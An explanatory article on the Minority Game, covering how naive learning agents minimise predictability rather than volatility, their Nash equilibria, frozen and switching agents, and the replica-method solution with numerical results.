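# The Minority Game: its stationary state, its Nash equilibria, and the difference between minimising predictability and minimising volatility

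## What are the rules of the Minority Game, and what do predictability and volatility measure?

The Minority Game is a model in game theory and statistical physics in which many agents repeatedly choose between two sides, and those on the less crowded side win. Drivers choosing between two roads face this kind of problem, as do traders who prefer to sell when most others are buying. No choice can be right for everyone, because if all agents think the same side is better, they crowd it. The physicists Damien Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang introduced the game in 1997 in *Emergence of Cooperation and Organization in an Evolutionary Game*, and it became a standard model of crowds whose members use simple rules to learn from experience.

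Predictability measures how well someone who sees the public information could forecast the winning side. Volatility measures the size of the swings between the two sides, and it equals the agents' total losses. Agents who learn from their own gains and losses make the outcome as unpredictable as they can. In general, they neither reach a Nash equilibrium, a state in which nobody can gain by changing her own choice alone, nor minimise their total losses. The stable Nash equilibria are minima of volatility.

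### From El Farol to the Minority Game

The Minority Game grew out of a puzzle about El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe. In *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality*, the economist W. Brian Arthur (1994) imagined 100 people who decide each week whether to go, without consulting one another and knowing only the attendance in past weeks. The evening is pleasant if fewer than 60 turn up. Any forecast that everyone shares turns out wrong, because everyone goes if they all expect a quiet night and nobody goes if they all expect a crowd.

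No forecast could be correct for everyone, so Arthur gave each person a few simple predictors of their own, such as "the same as last week", "the average of the last four weeks" or "the same as five weeks ago". Each person acted on the one that had recently been most accurate. In computer runs, the average attendance settled at 60, although the predictors in use kept changing. Arthur explained informally that if most predictors forecast a crowd, few people come, and the predictors that forecast low numbers are then rated more accurate. He added that an exact argument looked hard to make.

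Challet and Zhang simplified the puzzle enough to make an exact argument possible. They moved the threshold from 60 per cent to one half, which made the two options symmetric. They also replaced the attendance figures with a record of which side had won, and the predictors with fixed lists of instructions. The review *Minority Games* (Yeung and Zhang, 2008) explains that these changes greatly shrink the space of possible information and forecasts. Average attendance is now one half by symmetry, so the remaining question is how much attendance fluctuates around that average.

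Economists would call the Minority Game a congestion game, in which the benefit of using a facility depends on how many others use it. *The minority game* (Kets, 2007) classifies it this way. The classification matters later because game theorists know a good deal about the outcomes that learning leads to in congestion games.

### One round, step by step

The game has N agents, with N odd so that one side is always in the minority. At the start of each round, all agents see the same information pattern μ, which takes one of P values. In the original game, the pattern is the list of the last M winning sides, so P = 2^M, and a memory of three rounds gives eight patterns. Andrea Cavagna observed that the size of the swings hardly changes if a random signal replaces the true history, provided that everyone receives the same signal. Most theoretical work therefore draws μ independently in each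 round, with equal probability for each of the P values. A random pattern doesn't directly affect payoffs and matters only because the agents let their actions depend on it.

Each agent has two rule tables, each listing one action, +1 or −1, for every pattern. Physicists call a rule table a "strategy", which means something else in game theory, and Kets calls it a "response mode". With P patterns there are 2^P possible tables, so there are 256 for eight patterns and more than four billion for 32. A separate coin toss sets each entry before the first round, and the entries never change afterwards. An agent in a game with four patterns might hold the following pair.

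| Last two winning sides | First table | Second table | Her action |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1, −1 | +1 | +1 | always +1 |
| −1, +1 | −1 | +1 | depends on the table she uses |
| +1, −1 | +1 | −1 | depends on the table she uses |
| +1, +1 | −1 | −1 | always −1 |

Her tables agree on half of the patterns, as is typical for tables filled at random. On those patterns she has no choice, however much she learns. Summed over the population, these forced actions favour one side for each pattern, and the agents can counteract this bias only through the patterns on which their tables differ.

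The agent keeps a score U for each of her two tables and uses a table with probability proportional to exp(ΓU), where Γ is the learning rate. When Γ is small, she is only slightly more likely to use the table with the higher score. In the original game Γ is infinite, so she uses the table with the higher score and chooses between them with equal probability if the scores are tied.

Her chosen table and the pattern fix her action a, and the sum of all N actions is the aggregate outcome A. Her payoff is −aA. If three of five agents choose +1 and two choose −1, then A = +1, the three in the majority lose 1 each, the two in the minority gain 1 each, and the group loses 1 in total. If four choose +1 and one chooses −1, then A = +3, the four lose 3 each, the other gains 3, and the group loses 9. The total payoff is always −A², because the agents' actions sum to A. Challet and Zhang had given each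 winner one point instead, but Marsili, Challet and Zecchina (1999), in *Exact solution of a modified El Farol's bar problem*, report that the collective behaviour is qualitatively the same under both rules, and the linear payoff makes the mathematics far easier.

At the end of the round every agent updates the scores of both her tables, the one she used and the one she left idle:

U(new) = U(old) − (the table's action for this pattern) × A / P

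If A came out at +1, each table that prescribed −1 gains 1/P and each table that prescribed +1 loses 1/P. If both of an agent's tables prescribe the same action, their scores change by the same amount and she learns nothing about which is better. The formula uses the A that actually occurred, which includes her own action, so she scores the table she didn't use as if using it would have left A unchanged. Marsili and colleagues call agents who keep score this way "naive".

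An agent who sees the pattern before she acts doesn't need tables, because she could work out the best action for each pattern separately. Marsili and colleagues acknowledge this. They justify the restriction by the effort of computation, which leads people to simplify complicated decisions, but concede that this may fit a trip to a bar better than a financial market. Filling the tables at random looks just as arbitrary, since economists usually pick rules that make behavioural sense. Kets defends it well: no rule in a game of this kind is sensible in itself, because any table, however odd, does well if enough opponents hold tables that recommend the opposite.

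The complexity ratio α = P/N is the number of information patterns per agent, so it is small when many agents react to few patterns. For large N, the main features of the game depend on P and N only through this ratio.

### Predictability, volatility and the split between them

Predictability and volatility are both averages taken after the agents have settled into a long-run pattern of behaviour. They differ in whether one averages before or after squaring.

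- Predictability, H: for each pattern, take the average of A over the rounds in which that pattern appears, and square it. H is the mean of these squares over all P patterns.
- Volatility, σ²: square A in every round, and take the mean over all rounds.

If A is +5 half of the time and −5 the other half after a given pattern, its average is zero, so the pattern adds nothing to H but contributes 25 to the average that gives σ². If A is always +5 after that pattern, the pattern contributes 25 to both.

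H is positive exactly when the pattern helps predict the winning side. Marsili and colleagues interpret H as a measure of what a newcomer could exploit. A newcomer who has watched the game long enough knows the average outcome for each pattern and can choose the opposite side. If the average for some pattern is +10, she plays −1 and expects to gain 9, because her own entry shifts the outcome by one. If H is zero, she does no better than by tossing a coin.

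Since the agents together lose A² in a round, σ² is their average total loss, and σ²/N is the average loss per agent. Volatility also reflects how many places on the winning side go unused. The number of winners is (N − |A|)/2, which Challet and Marsili's *Phase Transition and Symmetry Breaking in the Minority Game* approximates as (N − σ)/2. If 101 agents each choose a side by tossing a coin, the variances of their independent actions add up to σ² = 101. This makes σ about 10, so about 45 agents win, compared with 50 under a perfect division. This coin-toss level, σ² = N, is the usual benchmark. Agents coordinate to some degree if their volatility is below it, and would do better to ignore all information if their volatility is above it.

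Volatility contains predictability as one of its parts. To see how, fix a pattern and suppose that the agents draw their tables independently of one another, each with steady probabilities. For any random quantity the mean of the square equals the square of the mean plus the variance, and the variance of a sum of independent terms is the sum of their variances. Hence, for the given pattern,

average of A² = (average of A)² + the sum of the variances of the individual actions.

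An agent's variance depends on how evenly she divides her use between her tables. Let her choice bias m be the probability that she uses the first table minus the probability that she uses the second. It runs from −1 to +1; it is 0 if she uses both equally, and ±1 if she is "frozen", that is, if in the long run she uses only one. For a pattern on which her tables agree, her action is certain and its variance is zero. For a pattern on which they differ, her action averages +m or −m, and since its square is always 1, its variance is 1 − m². Averaging over the patterns gives the formula that Challet, Marsili and Zecchina, in *Statistical mechanics of systems with heterogeneous agents*, use throughout their analysis:

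σ² = H + Σ d(1 − m²)

The sum runs over the agents, and d is the share of patterns on which an agent's two tables differ. With tables filled at random d is close to one half, so the random part comes to about N(1 − Q)/2, where the self-overlap Q is the population average of m². In a game without patterns the two options are simply the two sides, d equals 1, and the formula shortens to

σ² = H + Σ(1 − m²).

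The agents' losses come from a steady bias that outsiders could exploit and from the noise in the agents' own choices. Lowering H without adding noise lowers the total loss. But agents can also remove the bias by choosing more randomly, and the added noise then cancels some or all of the gain. H equals the total loss only when every agent is frozen.

The split also distinguishes two meanings of "choosing at random". Agents who toss a coin between the two sides have σ² = N and H = 0. Agents who toss a coin between their two tables also have a volatility of about N, but it is half noise and half H. H is positive because each agent's two tables give the same action on half of the patterns, and these forced actions do not cancel exactly across agents. The total loss is the same in both cases, but an outsider could profit only in the second.

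The formula assumes that agents' actions vary independently. If many agents switch tables at the same moment, their actions vary together, so the variances no longer simply add up and σ² can exceed what the formula allows.

Authors also define σ² differently. In *Statistical mechanics of socio-economic systems with heterogeneous agents*, De Martino and Marsili first define it for resource problems in general as the fluctuation around each pattern's own average, which is σ² − H in the notation above. For the Minority Game they use the average of A², like most of the literature. Yeung and Zhang subtract the square of the overall average of A, which makes no real difference because that average is zero by symmetry. The choice of definition matters because under the narrower one the volatility of frozen agents is always zero, however much they lose. Here σ² always includes H.

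### Three agents and one pattern

The smallest useful example has three agents and a single pattern, so the pattern carries no information and each agent's choice bias m is her average action.

| Choice biases | Values that A takes | H | Random part | σ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | always +3 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| (0, 0, 0) | ±1 in three rounds of four, ±3 in the fourth | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| (1, −1, 0) | ±1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

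When all three agents always choose +1, each loses 3 in every round and the outcome is perfectly predictable. When all three toss coins, the outcome is perfectly unpredictable and the group loses 3 per round, the coin-toss level for N = 3. In the last row, one agent always chooses +1, another always chooses −1, and the third tosses a coin. The first two cancel each other out, so the outcome is just as unpredictable as with three coin tosses, but the group loses only 1 per round, the lowest loss possible with an odd number of agents. Marsili and colleagues point out that any two agents who could talk would want to agree to take opposite sides, but the rules forbid them to communicate.

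The last two rows have the same predictability, but the losses in one are three times those in the other.

We can also judge the rows by whether they are Nash equilibria, a concept from game theory. A pure strategy is to always choose the same side or, in the full game, the same table. A mixed strategy assigns probabilities to the options, and when there are two options, m is enough to specify it. A learning agent's m has the same form, but it results from her scores and not from a decision. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can raise her expected payoff if only she changes her strategy. The equilibrium is strict if every player would lose by changing, and weak if some player would break even.

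To check the rows, let B be the average sum of the other agents' actions. An agent who plays a has an expected payoff of −a(a + B), which equals −1 − aB because a is ±1. The −1 comes from adding her own weight to the side she joins, and it is the same for either side. The −aB term is largest when her action has the opposite sign to B.

In the first row, each agent faces B = 2. She gets −3 by staying and would get +1 by switching, so (1, 1, 1) is not an equilibrium. In the second row, B = 0 for everyone and both sides yield −1. Nobody gains by switching, so (0, 0, 0) is a weak Nash equilibrium. In the third row, the agent who always plays +1 faces B = −1. She expects 0 if she stays and −2 if she switches, and the agent who always plays −1 is in the mirror-image position. The third agent faces B = 0 and is indifferent, so (1, −1, 0) is also a weak Nash equilibrium. Even with three players,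 we can therefore infer very little about losses from knowing that a state is a Nash equilibrium.

### What the first simulations found

The full game, with its many patterns and random tables, first yielded to the computer. Savit, Manuca and Riolo, in *Adaptive Competition, Market Efficiency, Phase Transitions and Spin-Glasses*, simulated populations of between 11 and 1,001 agents with two tables each. The agents always used the table with the better record, and the patterns were true histories of the last M winning sides. For 101 agents the researchers ran 32 games of 10,000 rounds at each memory length, with new random tables every time. (They counted the people on one side, which makes their variance a quarter of σ² and puts their coin-toss level at N/4.)

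With a short memory, the volatility was far above the coin-toss level and varied widely from one set of random tables to the next. As the memory grew, the volatility fell to a minimum well below the coin-toss level at M = 6, then rose slowly back towards that level. Other population sizes gave curves of the same shape, with the minimum at a different M. When Savit and colleagues plotted σ²/N against α = 2^M/N, the results for all populations fell close to a single curve. At small α, σ²/N grows in proportion to 1/α, so for a fixed number of patterns the total loss rises with the square of the population. At large α, the loss per agent no longer depends on the population size.

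The first estimate put the minimum near α = 0.5, but it used only whole-number memories. Each extra round of memory doubles α, so for 101 agents the nearest available values are 0.32 and 0.63. In *The Structure of Adaptive Competition in Minority Games*, Manuca, Li and colleagues tested values in between by merging some of the rows in the tables, which allows numbers of patterns that are not powers of two. This moved the estimate to about 0.35. Challet and Marsili compared games with 32, 64 and 128 patterns and estimated 0.34. The later exact calculation by Challet and colleagues gives 0.3374.

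In the same simulations, Savit and colleagues tested predictability by counting how often each side won after each possible history. For 101 agents with a memory of four rounds, both sides won equally often after every one of the 16 histories, so the history did not help predict the winner. With a memory of six rounds, some histories favoured one side, and some agents won more than half of the time, which none did at shorter memories. H measures only how well the winner can be predicted from histories of the length the agents remember. In the game with a memory of four, histories of five rounds did help to predict the winner, but the agents could not use them because their tables covered only four.

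The critical value of α therefore separates a predictable phase above it, where H is positive, from an unpredictable phase below it, where H is zero. Far above the critical value, the volatility is close to the coin-toss level because, as Challet and Marsili show, there are so many patterns per agent that hardly anyone finds one table consistently better. Most agents therefore use both tables about equally, and roughly half of σ² is unexploited predictability.

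Below the critical value of α, volatility can change while predictability stays at zero. For 101 agents with a memory of five rounds, α is 0.32, the history doesn't help predict the outcome, and volatility is still below the coin-toss level. With a shorter memory, the outcome remains just as unpredictable, but volatility, and with it the agents' losses, rises above that level. The increase depends on how fast the agents learn. Challet and colleagues note that in this phase σ² increases with the learning rate Γ, which was infinite in the early simulations because agents always switched to the leading table.

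## What does the simplest version, without information, already show?

Without information patterns, agents have no rule tables or forced actions, and each learns directly whether to prefer +1 or −1. In *Trading behavior and excess volatility in toy markets*, Marsili and Challet (2000) used this version to study two causes of high volatility: agents neglect their own impact on the outcome, and they react too strongly to recent outcomes. Neglecting impact raises volatility even when agents learn slowly, and this can be seen with just two agents.

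### Two agents

If two agents choose the same side, A is +2 or −2 and each loses 2. If they choose different sides, A is 0 and neither loses anything. Suppose they choose independently, with choice biases m1 and m2. The average outcome is m1 + m2, so

H = (m1 + m2)².

They choose the same side with probability (1 + m1·m2)/2, and A² is then 4, so

σ² = 2 + 2·m1·m2.

Each agent bears half of this loss, so her expected payoff is −1 − m1·m2.

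In the (m1, m2) plane, H is zero on the line m1 = −m2, which runs from (1, −1) through (0, 0) to (−1, 1). Volatility falls from 2 in the middle of this line to 0 at its two ends, and it is zero nowhere else.

| Choice biases | H | σ² | Payoff of each agent | Nash equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 2 | −1 | yes, weak |
| (0.5, −0.5) | 0 | 1.5 | −0.75 | no |
| (1, −0.5) | 0.25 | 1 | −0.5 | no |
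| (1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes, strict |

At (0.5, −0.5), the first agent chooses +1 three times out of four and the second chooses −1 three times out of four. Their biases cancel, so an observer cannot predict the outcome, but they still pick the same side in three rounds out of eight and each lose 0.75 per round on average. If the first agent always chose +1, she would pick the same side as the second in only a quarter of the rounds, and her average payoff would rise to −0.5. The second agent could gain as much by always choosing −1. The state is therefore not a Nash equilibrium, although its predictability is as low as possible.

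When the first agent makes this change, the outcome becomes more predictable (H rises from 0 to 0.25), but σ² falls from 1.5 to 1. If the second agent then switches to always choosing −1, both H and σ² fall to zero.

A naive agent overlooks the gain because she judges the two sides by A, which includes her own action. At (0.5, −0.5), A averages zero, so both sides look equally good to her. But the other agent's action averages −0.5, so playing +1 gives her −0.5 on average and playing −1 gives her −1.5. The slopes of H and σ² differ in the same way. If the first agent raises m1 slightly, H changes at the rate 2(m1 + m2), which includes her own bias, and σ² changes at the rate 2·m2, which does not. Her payoff changes at the rate −m2, so she gains exactly when σ² falls.

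The point (0, 0) is an equilibrium for a different reason. Each agent faces an opponent who tosses a coin, so she loses 1 per round on average whatever she does and cannot gain by changing alone. But σ² has a saddle point there, not a minimum. It falls to 2 − 2t² if the agents shift their biases by t in opposite directions and rises to 2 + 2t² if they shift in the same direction. If chance moved the pair to (0.1, −0.1), each agent would do better by moving further from zero. Naive agents have no reason to do so, because A still averages zero, but agents who allow even slightly for their own impact move on towards (1, −1).

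If the two agents could make a contract, as Marsili and colleagues imagine, they could let a single coin toss decide which of them plays +1. Both biases would then be zero, but neither agent would lose. The formula for σ² doesn't apply here, because the shared coin makes the two actions correlated.

### Slow learning removes predictability

Now let there be N agents, each with one score for +1 and one for −1. Only the difference between the scores affects her choice, so let her score gap Δ be half the amount by which the score of +1 exceeds the score of −1. After each round, every naive agent updates it in the same way:

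Δ(new) = Δ(old) − A/N

If most agents chose +1, A is positive and everyone becomes less inclined to choose +1. (Marsili and Challet divide by N where the full game, as set out above, divides by P. This only changes the scale on which we measure the learning rate.) Under the exponential choice rule, the agent's choice bias is

m = tanh(ΓΔ),

where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to +1 and passes through 0 at 0.

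When the learning rate Γ is small, one round hardly changes any agent's behaviour, and the random swings in A largely cancel over many rounds. We can then follow the average of A, which is the sum of the agents' choice biases.

1. In each round, every score gap changes on average by −(average of A)/N.
2. The slope of tanh turns a small change in Δ into a change in m that is Γ(1 − m²) times as large.
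3. Adding these changes over all N agents changes the average of A by −Γ(1 − Q) × (average of A), where the self-overlap Q is the population average of m².

The average outcome therefore shrinks by the fraction Γ(1 − Q) in every round. If 100 agents all start with m = 0.5 and Γ is 0.1, the average of A falls from 50 to about 46 after one round. It keeps shrinking towards zero, and so does its square, H. Marsili and Challet derive the same result for any choice rule in which m increases with Δ, even if the rule differs between agents. Learning must be slow enough, because agents who react too strongly overshoot and can swing from side to side together.

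Each agent moves towards the side that has recently been less crowded, and the bias disappears because they all do so, though none of them is trying to make the outcome unpredictable. In this version they can always remove the bias completely, since N agents have only one average to cancel. With patterns, they have P averages to cancel, and an agent who switches tables may change her action for many patterns at once. Challet explains in *Competition between adaptive agents* that this limited control is why H does not always reach zero in the full game.

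### The starting scores determine the end state

Many combinations of choice biases add up to zero, and the agents' starting scores determine which one they reach. Each round, the update subtracts the same amount, A/N, from every agent's score gap, so the differences between agents' gaps never change.

Learning therefore determines only one number, the common shift δ. If Δ1, …, ΔN are the starting gaps, the agents stop where

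tanh(Γ(Δ1 + δ)) + … + tanh(Γ(ΔN + δ)) = 0.

As δ increases, the left side rises steadily from −N to +N, so exactly one value of δ solves the equation.

Two very slow learners can reach (0.5, −0.5) in this way. Suppose the first starts with ΓΔ = 1.1, so that she chooses +1 in about 90 per cent of rounds, and the second starts with no preference. Their gaps must end up equal and opposite, so both values of ΓΔ fall by 0.55, to 0.55 and −0.55. The choice biases are then almost exactly 0.5 and −0.5. Learning stops there because no predictability is left, even though either agent could gain 0.25 per round by always playing one side.

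Marsili and Challet describe the end state as the one "closer" to the initial condition. This is literally true for two agents if we measure distance in score gaps. With more agents it is only loosely true, because a common shift is not usually the shortest route to a state with H = 0.

We can check in the same way whether the end state is a Nash equilibrium for any number of agents. The biases add up to zero, so an agent with bias m faces opponents whose actions add up to −m on average. Her expected payoff is −1 + m². If she always played the side she favours, it would be −1 + |m|, a gain of |m|(1 − |m|). The gain is largest, at 0.25, when |m| = 0.5, and it does not shrink as the population grows. The other agents would together gain as much as she does.

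An agent has nothing to gain only if her m is 0, +1 or −1. Slow learning never pushes m to ±1, because that would take an infinite score gap and the common shift in scores is finite, so the agents generally do not end at a Nash equilibrium.

The starting scores also determine how much the agents lose. If 50 of 100 agents start with a preference for +1 and the other 50 with an equally strong preference for −1, their biases cancel from the beginning, so slow learning leaves their preferences unchanged.

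| Starting value of ΓΔ in the two halves | Final choice biases | σ² | Gain from always playing the favoured side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| +0.5 and −0.5 | ±0.46 | 79 | 0.25 |
| +1 and −1 | ±0.76 | 42 | 0.18 |
| +2 and −2 | ±0.96 | 7 | 0.03 |

H is zero in every row, but the total loss varies more than tenfold. Marsili (2001), in *Market mechanism and expectations in minority and majority games*, concluded that the final state is more efficient when agents' prior beliefs are stronger and more varied. De Martino and Marsili likewise concluded that when starting scores are drawn from a random distribution, a wider spread lowers volatility.

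Strong starting preferences reduce volatility only if they differ between agents. If we add 3 to every starting value in the table, all 100 agents begin with a stronger preference for +1, but the shift common to all agents cancels this addition and the final states are the same. Yeung and Zhang write that volatility decreases as the starting scores increase, but this holds only if the increase also moves the agents' scores further apart.

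According to the review *Statistical Mechanics of Competitive Resource Allocation using Agent-based Models* (2013), starting scores also affect the stationary state in the full game, but only in the unpredictable phase, where a large enough initial difference between the scores of an agent's two tables prevents large fluctuations.

### Agents who start alike

Slow naive learners reach a Nash equilibrium only if none of them starts with a preference. Every choice bias then starts at zero and stays there, apart from small random movements. This is the symmetric Nash equilibrium, in which everyone tosses a coin and σ² = N.

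The derivation above shows that the stationary state is a Nash equilibrium if all agents start with the same score, even if that score is not zero. If they all begin with the same preference for +1, they all lose it at the same rate and end at m = 0. If their starting scores differ at all, some agents end with a bias strictly between 0 and ±1 and could gain by changing it. De Martino and Marsili's answer to whether the stationary state is a Nash equilibrium, "a resounding no", is therefore too strong for this version of the game. The exception is common because simulations often start all scores at zero.

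When H is zero, σ² equals N(1 − Q), which is largest when every bias is zero. The agents who end at the Nash equilibrium therefore lose more than they would in any other state that slow learning could have reached. Agents who start with different preferences lose less, although each of them could still improve her own payoff.

### Other ways of learning the same game

These results depend on how the agents learn. *Congestion, equilibrium and learning* (Kets and Voorneveld, 2007) analyses several well-known learning processes in the minority game with any odd number of players, and finds that the processes give considerably different predictions.

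Challet discusses a rule that needs no scores. An agent who wins repeats her choice, and an agent who loses switches sides with probability p. In a large population, if p = x/N for some fixed number x, the volatility is

σ² = 1 + 4x(1 + x/3).

With 1,001 agents and x = 1, σ² is about 6.3, compared with 1,001 for coin tossing. Only about one agent changes sides every two rounds, so the others face almost the same crowd each round. As x approaches zero, σ² approaches its minimum of 1. But if p stays the same as the population grows, a fixed share of the losers switches at once and σ² grows with N². The agents therefore need to know roughly how many of them there are to keep the volatility low.

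## What state do the agents of the full game settle into?

Challet, Marsili and Zecchina showed in 2000 that slow learning also lowers H to its minimum in the full game. Above the critical α of 0.3374, the agents reach the same state whatever their starting scores. Below it, there are many possible states, and which one they reach depends on those scores.

### Why learning lowers predictability

For a given pattern μ, let F(μ) be the sum of the forced actions, those of agents whose two tables agree. For an agent whose tables differ, let x(μ) be the action in her first table, so that the second prescribes −x(μ). Where her tables agree, set x(μ) to 0. Her free choices then contribute x(μ)m on average, where m is her choice bias, and

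average of A after μ = F(μ) + Σ x(μ)m.

H is the mean of the squares of these P averages. The random tables fix F and x before the first round, so only the choice biases can change.

The score gap Δ is now half the difference between the scores of an agent's first and second tables. A round with pattern μ changes it by −x(μ)A/P. Since A is typically of order √N, one round moves the gap very little. A table's score reflects its performance on all patterns only after about P rounds. Challet and colleagues therefore measure time τ in units of P rounds and average over faster changes.

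1. In one unit of τ each pattern comes up about once. The score gap changes by minus the mean, over patterns, of x(μ) × (average of A after μ).
2. If the agent raises m slightly, the average after μ changes at the rate x(μ), and its square changes at twice x(μ) times the average. The slope of H is therefore twice the mean in step 1, so dΔ/dτ = −½ ∂H/∂m.
3. As in the game without information, m = tanh(ΓΔ), so m changes Γ(1 − m²) times as much as Δ.

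Together these steps give

dm/dτ = −(Γ/2)(1 − m²) ∂H/∂m.

Every agent moves her bias in the direction that lowers H. Adding up the effects of all agents gives

dH/dτ = −(Γ/2) Σ (1 − m²)(∂H/∂m)²,

which is never positive. (The rate in the original paper is twice as large because of a factor of 2 inside the tanh, which changes only the speed.) The argument treats sums over many random rounds as equal to their averages, which is safe when learning is slow.

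As before, nobody aims at this: each agent favours the table that more often opposes the usual majority, and so makes that majority smaller.

A case with two patterns shows why H may not reach zero. Suppose an agent's first table prescribes +1 for both patterns and her second prescribes −1 for both. The others' actions average +1 after the first pattern and 0 after the second, and for simplicity they do not react to her. Then

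H = ½[(1 + m)² + m²].

H is 0.5 at m = 0 and reaches its minimum of 0.25 at m = −0.5. If she moved m closer to −1, she would reduce the bias after the first pattern but increase the bias after the second. She cannot treat the patterns separately, because switching tables changes her action after both.

### Switching agents and frozen agents

If the others' actions average +3 after the first pattern instead of +1, H is 4.5 at m = 0 and falls all the way to m = −1, where it is 2.5. It would fall further if m could go below −1. The agent's second table keeps gaining on the first even when she uses only the second, so her score gap grows without limit and she becomes frozen.

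In the stationary state, every agent either keeps switching between her two tables or is frozen. For a switching agent, the slope of H with respect to her bias is zero, so her two tables gain score at the same average rate. A frozen agent's bias is at a limit, and H would fall further if her bias could go past it. Challet and Marsili explain that a frozen agent has a good table that stays better while she uses it, whereas each of a switching agent's tables looks better when she is not using it.

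The second case arises because a naive agent's own action takes 1 off the score of the table she plays, but not off the score of the idle table. Challet, Marsili and Zhang (2000), in *Modeling Market Mechanism with Minority Game*, used this to work out how often she plays each table. Suppose the first table would earn her 0.6 more per round than the second, given how the others behave. If she plays the first table in 80 per cent of rounds, this effect lowers its score by an average of 0.8 per round and the second table's score by 0.2. The difference cancels the advantage of 0.6, so the two scores grow at the same rate.

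Her choice bias therefore equals the real payoff difference between her tables, as long as that difference is less than 1. If it is more than 1, she is frozen. (This holds for typical random tables, which differ on half of the patterns. If they differ on a share d, her bias is the payoff difference divided by 2d.)

Frozen agents also lose less than switching agents. Challet, Marsili and Zhang split each agent's average payoff into parts and found that the randomness of switching agents' own choices lowers their payoff, while frozen agents avoid this loss and gain from the bias that remains. In a large population with α = 1, their formulas give an average loss of about 0.06 per round for frozen agents and 0.56 for switching agents.

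The same two conditions hold in the long run even when learning is not slow. In *Continuum time limit and stationary states of the Minority Game*, Marsili and Challet (2001) observed that all the tables an agent still uses must gain score at the same average rate, and that those she has dropped must gain more slowly. These are exactly the conditions for a minimum of H when each table's frequency of use cannot be negative. The minimum therefore determines how often agents use each table in the long run, while their probabilities at any moment fluctuate around these frequencies. The next section examines how much those fluctuations weaken the claim.

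### One valley, sometimes with a flat floor

A process that only lowers H cannot get stuck in a local dip, because H is an average of squares, and each square contains a sum in which the biases appear only to the first power. Along any straight line through the space of biases, H is therefore either constant or a parabola that opens upwards. If two points are both minima, every point on the line between them is a minimum too, so all the minima form one connected set.

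H is a non-negative quadratic form, as Marsili and colleagues describe it, whose minima may fill a whole region. Challet and colleagues called it "positive definite", which is too strong because it would mean that H curves upwards in every direction and has a single lowest point. In the two-agent game without information, for example, H = (m1 + m2)² is zero all along the line m1 = −m2. The full game has N biases but only P averages, so whenever P is smaller than N, some combinations of changes in the biases leave every average, and hence H, unchanged.

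The minimum is unique for α down to 0.3374, although this seems to rule out a unique minimum for any α below 1. The reason is that some agents are frozen. All minima of H must have the same P averages, because if two of them differed, a point halfway between would have a smaller H than either. The slopes of H are then the same at all minima, so the same agents are frozen in each. Only the switching agents could differ between minima, and they would have to do so without changing any of the P averages. With random tables, that is impossible as long as there are fewer switching agents than patterns, so the minimum is unique while f < α, where f is the share of agents who switch.

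### What the replica method computes

We now know that the agents minimise H, but not how low H gets or how many agents freeze. For a particular set of tables, a computer can find the minimum directly. Challet and colleagues wanted a formula for a typical set of random tables in a very large population, and they took one from the physics of disordered magnets. In these magnets the forces between atoms are random but fixed, like the entries in the tables, and physicists look for the arrangement with the lowest energy, which corresponds to the minimum of H.

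The calculation first gives every combination of choice biases the weight exp(−βH), where β is an auxiliary number unrelated to the learning rate. Let Z be the sum of these weights. As β grows, the combinations with the lowest H dominate Z, and −(ln Z)/β approaches the minimum of H.

Next comes the average over all possible random tables. The average of ln Z is hard to compute, but the average of Zⁿ is manageable for whole numbers n, because Zⁿ describes n copies, or replicas, of the game that all have the same tables. The method uses the identity

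average of ln Z = limit, as n goes to 0, of (average of Zⁿ − 1)/n.

The replica method takes a formula derived for n copies of the game, where n is a whole number, and extends it to n = 0. The average over random tables also describes a single game, because in a large population nearly all tables give the same H/N.

After the averaging, the copies affect the result only through how similar their choice biases are. Finishing the calculation requires an assumption about these similarities, and the simplest, replica symmetry, is that every pair of copies is equally similar. If the energy had many separate valleys, two copies could end up in different ones and the assumption could fail, as it does when the method is applied to the volatility. H has one valley, and above the critical point that valley has a single lowest point, so any two copies end up in the same state. Marsili and colleagues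 give this as the reason replica symmetry is correct here.

The step from whole numbers to n = 0 is still unproven. The best reason to trust it is that Heimel and Coolen, in *Generating Functional Analysis of the Dynamics of the Batch Minority Game*, reached the same results without H or replicas, by following the learning process from round to round and averaging over the random tables. In their version, agents always use their highest-scoring table and update their scores only after the effects of many rounds have accumulated. In the limit of a very large population, the game reduces to one representative agent, who faces random noise and the delayed effects of her own past choices. Above the critical point they obtained the same distribution of choice biases, and their critical value, 0.33740, agrees to every digit given. Their solution assumes that the effects of a small temporary disturbance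 die out, an assumption that fails exactly at that value.

### The solution in numbers

In the solution above the critical point, each agent's choice bias m is drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance (1 + Q)/α, except that values above +1 are set to +1 and values below −1 are set to −1. Here Q, the self-overlap, is the population average of m². The distribution of m is therefore the central part of a bell curve with a spike of frozen agents at each end.

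The variance reflects the size of the biases that make one table better than another. The 1 in the numerator comes from the forced actions, and the Q comes from the agents' own preferences for particular tables. Because the variance is divided by α, the bell curve is narrower when there are more patterns per agent. A table's good and bad results then cancel more completely.

Q appears on both sides, because it determines the width of the bell curve and is itself an average over the result. To write this as an equation, let

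z = √(α/(1 + Q)),

and let f be the probability that a standard normal number lies between −z and +z. This f is the share of switching agents, and 1 − f is the share of frozen ones. Then

Q = (1 − f) + [f − √(2/π) · z · exp(−z²/2)] / z².

Each frozen agent contributes 1 to the average of m², which gives the first term, and the switching agents supply the rest. (Challet and colleagues label the height of one spike "the fraction of frozen agents", but the total is twice that, as in Heimel and Coolen's formula.)

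Once Q and f are known, the other quantities follow:

H/N = ½(1 + Q)(1 − f/α)²

σ²/N = H/N + ½(1 − Q).

H/N would equal ½(1 + Q) if the agents' biases were unrelated to the content of their tables. The squared factor shows how much of this predictability the agents fail to remove. The second formula splits volatility as in the first section, with d = ½.

Solving the equations for several values of α gives the following results.

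| α | Self-overlap Q | Frozen agents | H/N | Random part of σ²/N | σ²/N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3374 (critical) | 0.77 | 66% | 0 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.72 | 59% | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 43% | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 24% | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.3% | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.89 |

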